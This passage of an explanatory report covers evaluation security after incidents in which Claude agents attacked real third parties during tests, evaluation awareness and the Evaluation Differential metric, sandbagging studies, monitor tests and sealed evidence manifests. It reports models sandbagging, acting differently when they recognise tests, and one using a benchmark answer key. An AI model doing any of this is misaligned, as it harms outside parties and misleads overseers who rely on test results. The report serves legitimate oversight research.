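In August AISI announced that it would build finer network controls into its simulated networks and require a justification for internet access, which had been on by default. It also planned monitoring that could flag or block actions during a run, and checks that each task was correctly specified and could be solved by the intended route. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and what remained to be done. AISI (2026) later described this work as improvements to evaluation security, sandboxing and monitoring.

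Anthropic says that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing, while Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* says that AISI will run future evaluations without it. Anthropic's account fits AISI's August plan better, because the plan requires testers to justify access, which implies that they can sometimes have it.

Either way, the change can affect scores as well as risk, so AISI would need to run at least one model under both sets of rules before comparing new results with old ones.

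### Outside investigations

Much of the evidence about the first four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people interpret them and used its own models for much of the analysis. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check its reading of that case. In July it withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

Irregular's view of the misconfiguration would be particularly useful. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* confirms that Irregular built all four evaluations, and Anthropic said in July that Irregular was conducting its own investigation. Anthropic's reports mention both a misunderstanding between the companies and a misconfiguration, but don't explain which company was supposed to close the connection or check that it was closed. Another evaluator using the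 same kind of environment would need to know this to avoid repeating the error.

Critics have questioned the companies' motives more than their measurements. Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the new models are. AISI's case makes this less plausible because a government body reported it and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that developers could face criminal liability for such attacks, and that those who use the attacks for marketing are "playing with fire".

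METR is in a better position to check the findings. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents, includes transcripts from outside the period when they occurred, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. The initial eight-week term would end in early November if it started when Anthropic announced the agreement. METR had apparently not published its findings by mid-October. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. AISI also planned to have METR review AISI's own incident.

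METR also had to search its own evaluation records. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed account. Anthropic's first scan also seemed complete until the company found the missing transcripts.

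## Tests that a model can tell from real use

The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents mistook the real internet for a simulation. In most tests, though, a model that suspects it is in a simulation is correct. If it then behaves differently than it would with real users, the test doesn't show how it behaves in real use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, or apparent recognition, that it is being tested. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Evidence of evaluation awareness can be a remark in the model's reasoning, such as "this appears to be a test", or a pattern in its internal activity.

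### Cues that identify a test

Changing only a name in a request can make it look very different to a model. *Do LLMs comply differently during tests* describes two prompts that ask a model to forge an academic transcript with perfect grades, one naming Stanford University and the other an invented "Test University". The model has a tool for generating documents, so the experimenters can measure compliance by whether it uses the tool.

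An agent's environment usually contains many more cues. Suppose testers build a fake company to find out whether an agent would leak the company's files. The employees have names like John Doe, every file has the same creation date, the mail server holds only the emails the scenario needs, and one folder contains the script that scores the run. A real company might have any one of these oddities, but it is unlikely to have all of them. A capable agent will look around before it acts, so it is more likely to notice them.

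*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that in tests of agents, awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. If so, making the scenario more realistic, for example by correcting the file dates, won't help much when no real employer would ask for the task.

The form of a question can also identify a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The questions were extremely specific and combined many constraints. The model noticed this, guessed which benchmark they came from, then found the answer key and used it. Recognizing the test raised the model's score in this case, but in a test of misconduct it is more likely to make a model look better behaved than it is.

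Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite a study in which Anthropic read a model's internal activity. Anthropic found signs that the model recognized it was being tested on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

### Repeatable results that don't transfer

If testers restore the fake company to the same state before every run, fix the random seed and use batch-invariant software, the agent will see the same cues that it is being tested and behave well every time. The result is repeatable, but the agent might still leak files at a real company.

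*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) distinguishes a simulator's ability to vary conditions repeatably from real-world validity, which needs separate evidence that results transfer. In its hypothetical example, a robot's control program passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot. The simulation hid the fault because its gripper and clock were idealised. The paper proposes a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it needs. A test with excellent repeatability and isolation but no evidence of transfer therefore supports only a weak claim about deployment.

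The robot fails because the simulator got the physics wrong. A language model can behave differently than in real use even if the simulation is accurate in every respect that matters to the task, because it can respond to signs that it is in a simulation. Testers therefore can't dismiss an unrealistic file date.

### The Evaluation Differential

In May 2026 Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed a way to express this difference as a number. Choose a behaviour and a rule for scoring it. Let P_T be the average score when the tasks appear in test-like contexts, and P_D the average when the same tasks appear in contexts continuous with deployment, meaning ones that resemble ordinary use. The *Evaluation Differential* is

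ED = P_T − P_D

The testers only have to show that the model behaves differently in tests and in real use, not that it recognises a test. But they have to score both sets of answers the same way, because stricter grading of one set could make it look as if the model's behaviour had changed.

To compare different behaviours, Vishwarupe and colleagues divide ED by the typical spread of the scores:

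nED = ED / (σ + ε), where σ = √((σ_T² + σ_D²)/2)

Here σ_T and σ_D are the standard deviations of the scores in the two kinds of context. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

The following invented example shows why an overall score is not enough. Half the prompts are test-like and half resemble real use.

| Model | Bad behaviour, test-like | Bad behaviour, like real use | Overall | ED |
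|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| B | 2% | 18% | 10% | −16 points |

Both models have the same overall score, but in 10,000 real conversations A would misbehave about 1,000 times and B about 1,800 times. If the testers had used only test-like prompts, B would have looked five times as safe as A. For B, σ is about 0.29, so nED is about −0.55, conventionally a medium-sized effect.

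The general proof uses a more extreme pair of models. The first always shows the behaviour in test-like contexts and never in others, while the second shows it half the time in both. If there are equal numbers of each context, both models have an overall score of ½, but ED is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The overall score alone therefore doesn't determine ED.

An overall score can limit how often a behaviour occurs in real use if some of the test prompts resemble real use. If half of them do and the overall rate is 1%, the rate in use can be at most 2%. A suite made up only of test-like prompts sets no limit on the rate in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues' claim that no overall score can rule out quite different behaviour in tests and in real use is therefore slightly too strong.

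### Four classes of claim and the TRACE audit

How much a difference matters depends on the claim, so Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims into four classes:

- **ED-stable.** "The model can solve this task" remains true whatever the difference, because one genuine success proves it. An upper limit on bad behaviour also survives if the test provokes more of it than real use does.
- **ED-degraded.** "The model does this 5% of the time" becomes weaker. If testers know the direction of the difference, the 5% still serves as an upper or lower limit.
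- **ED-inverted.** A claim that some rate stays below a threshold can turn out to be the opposite of the truth. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, the claim is that it does so in at most 10% of real use, and ED is −20 points. The rate in use is then 5 + 20 = 25%.
- **ED-undetermined.** Nobody can estimate the difference, perhaps because the task has no counterpart in real use.

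To place a claim in one of these classes, they propose an audit called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation), which has five steps:

1. Write the claim down precisely, including the behaviour, scoring rule, threshold, model version and intended use.
2. Check the two sets of contexts. People who don't know which is which try to tell them apart, and the auditor lists the features that distinguish them.
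3. Collect the available evidence of recognition from the model's behaviour, its statements and, if the developer allows it, its internal activity.
4. Repeat the tasks in the contexts that resemble real use, with the same model version, and estimate ED. Then remove the suspected cues one at a time to see which of them change it.
5. Restate the claim according to its class, and publish the original and restricted versions side by side.

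TRACE had not been tested empirically when the paper appeared. Vishwarupe and colleagues had applied it only retrospectively, to public reports of three cases, and they call a first audit with a developer their most immediate priority. For BrowseComp, they would keep the claim that Opus 4.6 can reach its score under test conditions, but not the claim that it does equally well for ordinary users. They label the claim from the destructive-coding test "candidate ED-inverted", although the only evidence is internal recognition of the test. Since they say such recognition doesn't show a change in behaviour, "undetermined" seems the better label.

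The audit also depends on who chooses the contexts that represent real use. A developer could pick contexts where its model behaves well. The paper therefore proposes that outsiders be able to contest the choice.

### Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5

*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming in a test. Apollo Research evaluates models for deception and scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals). It tests for sandbagging by letting a model learn from its context that a high score might lead developers to remove the capability or block the model's release. Apollo then compares how the model answers the same kind of questions with and without this incentive.

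Earlier models had failed such tests. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to keep its capabilities so that it could pursue a long-term goal. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also lists evidence of sandbagging in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

GPT-5.5 did not underperform when given an incentive to do so. OpenAI's system card reports 100% accuracy on two question sets, with and without the incentive, and 99.6% on a third test in which the model had a reason to score below 50%. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found that, in the third test, 52% of the samples with the incentive showed moderate or stronger signs that the model thought it was in an alignment test, compared with 0% of those without. In some samples, the model called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval".

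GPT-5.5 answered 0.4% of all samples incorrectly. Even if all these errors were in the 48% of samples without clear signs of test awareness, its accuracy in those samples was at least 99.2%. This is some evidence that the high score did not depend on recognising the sandbagging test, which would give a model a reason to answer well. However, GPT-5.5 may have recognised the test in those samples too without writing so.

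Making the setting more realistic would not easily fix this test. The model showed awareness of being tested only when it had an incentive to sandbag, so the text that supplies the incentive probably also makes the situation look like a test. Testers can't remove that text without removing the incentive they want to study.

Rates of stated awareness are hard to compare between reports. The system card gives rates of 22.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.3% for a pre-release GPT-5.4 across all of Apollo's tests. Forkast later reported 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The two figures for GPT-5.5 must come from different tests or different versions of the model. The lower rate for GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that it notices tests less often or only that it mentions them less. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer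 bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model may remark that a task looks like a test without changing what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses *verbalized metagaming* for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It uses *oversight gaming* only for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean.

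A model's statements are also a poor guide to what goes on inside it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models and found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. But when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it was aware of being tested. The internal signal was only weakly correlated, below 0.19, with whether an answer contained such a sign. The separation may partly reflect other differences between test prompts and ordinary conversations, such as style.

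Some experiments support the objection directly. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering, one of the methods behind Fable 5's invisible safeguard, to suppress awareness of being tested. If that awareness had been hiding a bias towards self-preservation, the measured bias should have risen. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking it fell instead, from 33.2% to 22.4% or 27.0%, depending on the direction of steering. Steering towards awareness also lowered it, so the intervention may simply have disturbed the model.

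Other experiments show that awareness of being tested can change behaviour. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported that a method of training models not to scheme made covert actions rarer, but the models also became better at recognising tests. In one training run, stated awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount that the researchers then edited the models' reasoning, and covert actions became more common when they suppressed thoughts about being tested and less common when they added them. This is good evidence that awareness explains part of the improvement.

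A hypothetical example shows how large that part could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of tests when it is unaware and never when it is aware. Raising awareness from 2% to 20.6% would then lower the measured rate by about a fifth, from 9.8% to 7.9%, with no change in how the model behaves in real use. A larger fall would need another cause, such as better behaviour or awareness that the model doesn't state.

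Anthropic has steered its own models away from awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model less likely to say it was being tested and increased misaligned behaviour. The effect was smaller in Claude Opus 4.6, where suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts and had limited effects on other evaluations, according to Anthropic's findings quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. But the steering mostly reduced the awareness that the model stated and had little impact on unspoken awareness, so the limited effects don't show that awareness is harmless.

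Anthropic also suggests that misuse may have risen for another reason. Claude may recognise suspicious requests partly by considering whether they are tests, even with real users. If so, the steering disabled a protection that works in real use, and the unsteered test was the more accurate one. Testers could check this by applying the same steering to copies of real conversations that contain misuse attempts. If Claude cooperated more there too, Anthropic's explanation would be more plausible.

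The effect of evaluation awareness on compliance also depends on what kind of test the model identifies. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) compares remarks in Qwen3-32B's reasoning that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions with remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning contained the first kind. To check that the remarks affected compliance, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted them into runs that had shown no awareness, and 10 of the 11 insertions shifted compliance in the expected direction. A report that steering has "halved evaluation awareness" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which kind.

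This may help explain why results differ so much. An earlier study, *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, also steered models towards and away from awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the effect varied in size and direction between models.

Removing a model's remarks about being tested doesn't necessarily stop it from behaving differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models they had trained to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to Python code more often in tests than in real use. They regenerated the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7.0% more often in tests, and a smaller one used them 65.3% more often. Because this habit was trained into the models,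 the experiment shows that unspoken awareness of a test can drive behaviour, but not that it commonly does.

Together, these experiments support TRACE's choice to measure behaviour first, because whether a model mentions a test does not reliably show whether the test changed its behaviour.

### Withholding a result or testing closer to use

Some evaluators have withheld full results or declined to assess a model because it showed high awareness of being tested. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage Willison quotes, it said it did not trust the results "to be representative" of behaviour in similar real situations. Apollo declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. Heidari and colleagues describe what appears to be the same case, and say that the model mentioned being tested so often that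 the evaluator considered its tests unreliable.

Publishing the result with the rate of awareness, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, seems more useful. Readers can still discount the result and can also do calculations like the one above.

Another option is to build tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a method that replays earlier conversations with a new model before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models showed evaluation awareness about as often in these replays as in production, unlike in traditional evaluations. In a study of GPT-5.4, the method also predicted whether kinds of bad behaviour would become more or less common. For those whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with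 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Such replays could supply the realistic contexts that TRACE needs.

Realistic replays are harder to make for agents, because an agent's next step depends on files, tools and network services that no longer exist in the same state. OpenAI uses another model to simulate the missing responses, but this can introduce new cues. Replays also tend to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in a million conversations, a replay of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. Testers still need artificial scenarios for such cases, and a model can recognise those tests most easily.

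In a control test, where a red team stands in for the agent, the monitor can also respond to cues. In the opening example, the monitor might catch the 200 planted actions because they look more like attacks than a real agent's actions would. The company could borrow a step from TRACE and mix the planted actions with ordinary ones, then ask people who don't know which are which to pick out the planted ones. If people can do this from the wording alone, the perfect score may overstate how well the monitor will work against a real attack.

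## Sealed evidence manifests

A record of network access during each run would have saved Anthropic most of its search through old transcripts. Testers can keep similar records of everything else that affects a result. A *sealed evidence manifest* is a signed list of what the testers examined, where and how. It includes a digest of each piece of evidence, so anyone can detect later changes.

The manifest's own digest can serve as a stable identifier, so a claim that cites it stays tied to the listed model and files for as long as they exist.

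The phrase "sealed evidence manifest" is not an established standard, and similar phrases have different meanings. In *MathLedger* (2026), a research system for verifiable machine learning, an "evidence manifest" is a list of result files with their digests. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed format for testing agents, describes a planned "sealed manifest mode" that would hide the expected answers from the developers. In this report, sealing makes changes visible.

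### Digests, signatures and timestamps

SHA-256, a common method of computing digests, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. If one letter of the file changes, the digest changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. A reader who has the file and a trustworthy digest can recompute the digest and compare the two to check whether the file has changed.

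Comparing a file with its digest doesn't detect tampering if an attacker can replace both. Dhekne (2026) tested this in *Modelstamp* with a program that checks stored models before loading them. When Dhekne replaced both a file and its unsigned manifest, the check passed because the new file matched the digest in the new manifest.

A signature prevents this if the attacker doesn't have the signing key. Modelstamp uses a secret key shared by the person who signs and the person who checks, so anyone who can check a manifest can also forge one. A published test result needs a public-key signature instead. The testers sign with a private key and publish a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature but not to create one.

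A signature doesn't show when the testers signed. Modelstamp accepted an older signed file and manifest in place of newer ones, and a company could likewise present last year's good result as its latest. To get a *trusted timestamp*, the testers send the manifest's digest, but not the manifest itself, to an outside authority, which adds the time and signs both. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses timestamps in a common format, RFC 3161, in its design for signed records of AI assessments. A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain time, but not how long it had existed before then.

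### Building the manifest

Before the first run, the testers write down the claim, the number of runs, the scoring method and the allowed reasons for excluding a run, then timestamp this plan. Without a fixed plan, they could run 400 attempts and report the best 200, or look at the failures and then attribute them to the test machines.

A timestamped plan doesn't rule out a secret rehearsal. Testers can reduce this risk by preparing more cases than they need and using a public random number, released after the timestamp, to choose which ones to run. They could still have rehearsed every case, but couldn't pick the easy ones for the test.

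Next, the testers record the configuration, where possible using identifiers that always refer to the same version. A commit hash identifies the harness and scoring code, and a digest identifies the container's files. Outsiders can't compute a digest of a hosted model's weights, but the testers can record the model name they requested, the name in each response, and the settings, safeguards, region and time. If they don't know what hardware or number format the provider used, they should write "unknown" so that readers don't assume it was the usual one.

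The manifest should record measurements of the environment as well as declarations about it, including the result of trying to reach the internet from every machine and a digest of the network log. It should also give both the guaranteed memory and the kill limit.

During the run, the testers keep every attempt, including those that crash and those they later exclude. *AIREP* (2026) proposes a format for evidence about AI systems. In its experimental version for evaluations, a test marked "not run" can never become a pass, and missing evidence counts as "not measured". *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a program that runs models locally, keeps failed requests in its benchmark reports, and leaves missing measurements blank instead of entering zero.

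After the run, the testers compute a digest of each transcript and link the digests in a chain. Syed and Silaghi (2026), in *Pollard*, use such a chain to record the steps of an agent. In simplified form, if Dᵢ is the digest of transcript i and H is the digest function, then

zᵢ = H(i, Dᵢ, zᵢ₋₁)

Each value depends on the one before it, so the last one depends on every transcript and on their order. If somebody later edits or removes transcript 57, the last value no longer matches.

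Finally, the testers sign and timestamp the whole manifest. They should keep a copy of its digest in a separate store, since anyone who controls the only store could replace both the evidence and the seal. They also have to agree on an exact format for the file, because even an extra space changes the digest. MathLedger sorts the fields and removes the spaces before computing the digest.

### A manifest for the monitor test

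Suppose the testers in the opening example had written this manifest for their 200 planted actions. All its details are invented, and the digests are shortened.

```
claim         Monitor G blocks harmful actions planted in coding tasks
plan          sha256:4be1...  timestamped 1 Sep 2026, 08:00 UTC
attacker      200 red-team actions, sha256:7c90..., in place of agent M
permissions   may edit the repository, may not deploy
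monitor
  requested   G-2026-06-01, hosted, EU region
  answered    G-2026-06-01 (393 replies), refusal (4)
  settings    temperature 0, 20,000 tokens per action
  prompt      sha256:d2a8...
  safeguards  provider's classifiers on, fallback off
  serving     hardware, number format and batch size unknown
harness       commit a41f...
environment
  container   sha256:90ce...
  memory      4 GB guaranteed, 12 GB limit
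  network     declared: none; measured: 0 of 6 machines got out
  log         sha256:1b77...
runs          planned 200: blocked 193, missed 0,
              no verdict 4, killed at memory limit 3
controls      monitor off: 20 of 20 recorded as missed
              ordinary actions: 9 of 200 blocked
scoring       commit 58d3...
transcripts   420 files, last value of chain sha256:c6f4...
signed        test team, timestamped 3 Sep 2026, 17:20 UTC
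```

A reader first checks the signature with the test team's public key and confirms that the plan's timestamp is earlier than the first transcript's. The reader then recomputes the digests of whatever files the company has released and runs the scoring code on the transcripts to see whether it gives the same counts.

The counts add up to 200, so no planned run is missing, but the company was wrong to conclude that its monitor had caught every action. The monitor evaluated only 193 actions. The provider's classifiers blocked four requests, and three runs ended before the action reached the monitor. If all seven actions had reached the monitor and it had missed them, its miss rate would have been 3.5%.

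The controls rule out two trivial explanations for a perfect score. The monitor blocked only 4.5% of ordinary actions, so it did not avoid misses by blocking everything. With the monitor off, the scoring program correctly recorded 20 misses, which shows that it does not record every action as blocked.

The reader can also compare the manifest with the system in use, for example to check that the monitor still has 20,000 tokens per action. But the manifest lists the serving details as unknown, so the company can't use it to decide whether the vendor's new serving software matters. The company can see from that entry that it needs to ask the vendor or repeat the test.

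### Faults that the fields expose

The table matches the fields to the faults in the earlier cases. The last five rows are faults that no field would expose.

| Field | Fault it could expose | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamped plan | Claim or exclusions changed after the results | Doesn't reveal secret rehearsals |
| Model named in each response | Fallback to another model | Depends on the provider's honesty |
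| Number format, digest of weights | A quantised copy | Needs access to the weights |
| Safeguards and refusals | Blocked answers counted as failures or successes | Classifier version may be unknown |
| Memory and time limits | Runs killed for lack of resources | Needs a comparison at other limits |
| Harness commit and token budget | Scores from different set-ups compared as if equal | None if both are complete |
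| Measured network access | Unintended internet connection, answers found online | Covers only the machines checked |
| Count of every run | Dropped failures | Needs a fixed plan |
| Scoring commit and controls | A success check that accepts failures | Controls may miss some errors |
| Chain of transcript digests | Transcripts edited after the test | Doesn't cover edits before sealing |
| **No field** | The model behaves well because it recognises a test | |
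| **No field** | The provider changes the model or serving software without reporting it | |
| **No field** | A serving fault that even the provider hasn't noticed | |
| **No field** | Planted actions that are easier to catch than real ones | |
| **No field** | A tester who invents the transcripts | |

A manifest helps other teams investigate some of these faults. For example, a team can inspect the planted actions for obvious cues, but only if it can obtain them.

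### Three working examples

Parts of this already exist in software. The three systems below come from new preprints of 2026, and their own developers did the testing.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a system that controls what agents are allowed to do. A program generates the paper's reported results from a manifest after checking its entries. The manifest contains a digest of each result file, the command that produced it, the source code version and the model provider's settings. If a required file, digest or denominator is missing, the program can't build the paper, so a result can't easily be left out by accident.

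Zhang's rules also cover bad results. A complete record of a failed test is still valid for publication, and a preliminary check that failed still counts as a failure even though later runs succeeded. In one comparison, agents completed the task in all 15 runs of each arm, but Zhang also reports that only 13 of the 15 were fully correct. If Zhang corrects a defect partway through, all the affected runs have to start again. Zhang does not claim the evidence is tamper-proof, because an administrator with database access could alter it.

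Pollard shows how to seal evidence that has to stay private. Syed and Silaghi publish digests of their private run records, so an auditor with access to the records can check them against the published totals. In their tests, verification detected all 1,470 deliberate changes to the records and flagged none of the 120 permitted edits. They also kept every trial in a study of hosted models, where the main result, that 128 of the 162 trials ended in compatibility errors, would have been hidden if they had reported only the other 34.

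The same study shows how a sealed record can be wrong. Before a second round of tests, Syed and Silaghi signed a record of their plans and spending so far. A process from the first round was still running after someone had interrupted its terminal, so the spending figure was too low. The signature alone would not have revealed the error, which they found by checking the record against a separate program that tracked their spending. They then stopped the second round.

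Modelstamp stores a manifest next to a model file and checks the file and the installed software before loading the model. Dhekne tested 14 software changes and eight attacks or edits, and all 22 tests gave the expected result. Modelstamp correctly raised no alarm when six unrelated packages changed. When a package the model used was changed along with those six, Modelstamp reported only that package.

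Dhekne warns against reading 14/14 and 8/8 as detection rates. The cases test whether the program follows its own design, and in four of the eight security cases the program was expected to *accept* the altered or outdated files. The score of 8/8 therefore includes four successful attacks or edits. Modelstamp also doesn't yet track PyTorch, the software that many language models run on.

### A seal shows integrity, not truth

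The main objection to manifests is that they show only that a record hasn't changed since somebody sealed it. *MemStrata* (2026), a paper on memory for AI systems, acknowledges that hashes and signatures don't prevent a malicious reporter from inventing a run, using known answers or selecting favourable results. The company report *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (2026) publishes digests of 41 result files but deliberately omits its method, architecture and configuration. If the company later releases a file, readers can confirm that it is the original, but they can't judge whether the test was fair.

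Honest testers can also seal evidence that contains a mistake. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, audited a benchmark of 102 cases in which scripts from an AI-driven system were supposed to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Each case's folder was labelled with the public catalogue number of one vulnerability, but in 58 cases the script inside contained a different number. At least two of these scripts tested a different vulnerability from the one on the label.

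Digests would not have revealed the error, because neither the label nor the script had been altered. A manifest would have helped only if it recorded the intended target separately from the target named in the script, and someone compared the two. For the same reason, a manifest needs separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered.

Chen also checked the programs that decided whether a reproduction had succeeded. For 30 cases that had produced some sign of success, Chen repeated the attempt on a version of the software in which the vulnerability was supposedly fixed. If the same sign appeared again, it could not have come from that vulnerability.

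| | Sign disappeared after the fix | Sign remained after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Script reported success | 6 | 11 |
| Script did not report success | 4 | 9 |

The scripts' checks recognised 6 of the 10 genuine reproductions, a sensitivity of 60%, and correctly rejected 9 of the 20 false ones, a specificity of 45%. Of the 17 successes they reported, 11 were false. In a separate check, 7 of 19 scripts signalled success even on harmless input.

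The sample is small, so the 95% intervals are wide (31% to 83% for sensitivity and 26% to 66% for specificity). All the cases come from one benchmark, and Chen calls the results exploratory. Chen's standard for a false success is also imperfect, because in some cases the "fixed" version came from outdated software sources that contained no fix and may still have been vulnerable. This would make the specificity look worse than it was. But some errors are clear from the code, such as scripts that force a crash in any version of the software.

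If a cyber capability test used checks like these, it would credit a model with some attacks that did nothing and miss others that worked. Sealing the result would not correct these errors, but a manifest that included the scoring code would let outsiders find them. Chen's two tests, on fixed software and on harmless input, are also the reason to include controls in a manifest.

One way to answer the objection is to compare the record with a second one that the harness didn't write. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks in use and found that none kept any record except the harness's own. Even the best AI model asked to audit such records missed half of the alterations. Adding an independent record exposed both omissions and fabrications.

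Syed and Silaghi's tests support this. They placed a separate program between the agent and its tools to count every call. This count showed that 120 tool calls were missing when they set Pollard to record only model calls, and 240 model calls were missing when they set it to record only tool calls. All 720 records in the experiment passed the integrity check, apparently including the incomplete ones.

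In the monitor test, the provider's usage record could serve as the second record. It should show 397 requests to the monitor, 197 for the planted actions that reached it and 200 for the ordinary ones. If it shows 900, the testers would need to account for the extra requests. This check relies on the provider, so it is weaker when the provider is also the tester.

A manifest also can't guarantee that the listed file is the one that ran. Fisa notes that someone could replace a model file after Caleta checks it but before the model loads. Attestation, which uses hardware to sign a statement of what is running, is meant to reduce this risk.

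### Confidentiality and cost

Publishing a full record could expose attack methods, private test questions, customer data or details of a company's safeguards. Publishing the questions would also contaminate later tests. Testers can instead publish the files' digests and show the files only to an auditor, as Pollard's design allows. By default, Caleta stores only the digest and length of a benchmark prompt.

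Digests don't hide short or predictable text, however. If a field contains one of ten possible settings, an outsider can compute all ten digests and see which one matches. The testers can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before computing the digest and giving the string only to the auditor.

A separate digest for each transcript also lets an auditor check a sample. Suppose 10 of the 200 transcripts of planted actions are false, and the auditor can recognise a false one by comparing it with the provider's log. Checking 20 at random gives a 66% chance of finding at least one false transcript, and checking 50 gives about 95%. The auditor has to choose the sample after the testers seal the manifest, or the testers could prepare the chosen transcripts carefully.

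Sealed manifests require little computation. Modelstamp took 3.3 seconds to check a 1 GiB file. At that speed, a terabyte of model weights would take just under an hour, and a few hundred transcripts would normally take seconds.

Keeping the evidence available is harder. Chen found that only 59 of 104 papers on AI-driven vulnerability testing had files the public could still access. The files for two others expired between Chen's first check and the download. A digest can't restore a lost file, so someone has to pay for storage and keep old versions of the software. Chen tried to run 18 sets of files, of which 10 worked as supplied and one more worked after a small repair.

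A strict plan can also prevent testers from finishing. After the spending error, Syed and Silaghi had $2.64 left, too little to complete the second round as planned. They refused to shrink the study after seeing some results, so their comparison on hosted models remained incomplete. MemStrata's follow-up studies allowed changes to the plan but disclosed each one. This seems the better rule for a safety test, because a dated amendment lets readers judge whether the change favoured the result.

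### What existing guidance asks testers to report

In its playbook, OpenAI asks for much of what a manifest would contain. It says reports should give the claim, enough detail about the tasks to show what they test, and the model with its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. They should also give the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money, how testers elicited the model's performance, and how they checked for problems such as refusals and reward hacking. The list omits memory limits, measured network access, digests and signatures. OpenAI also allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. Testers could use digests to commit to the withheld details without publishing them.

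NIST's draft guidance, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026, also starts with the claim. According to a comment from Princeton University, the draft's first practice is to define the evaluation's objectives and its second is to select benchmarks that meet them. The draft focuses on capabilities, although NIST notes that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. In its comment, Princeton asks NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right, because an accurate score isn't enough.

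The EU's code places more emphasis on how hard testers try. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires providers to use at least state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model or being deceived by it. The methods must also match the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. The code also requires documentation, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* refers providers of the riskiest models to the safety chapter for their additional duties.

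But the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* applies to those providers' models, not to AI systems. The company in the example assembled a system from an agent, a monitor and a set of permissions, so the Code doesn't require the company to document its control test.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) excludes red-team tests of safeguards and tests of agents from its guidance. For agents, it refers readers to NIST's draft and an example protocol from METR. The monitor test involves both an attack and an agent, so the company would have to combine OpenAI's advice on testing safeguards with NIST's and METR's guidance on agents.

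## Proving which system ran

A signed manifest can name the wrong model. The manifest for the monitor test lists 393 replies from G-2026-06-01, based on the provider's own responses. The test team's signature shows that nobody has changed the manifest since it was signed, but the team never saw what ran on the provider's machines. The provider may have given a false name on purpose, or it may not have known which model ran, as when Anthropic's routing fault sent requests to the wrong servers.

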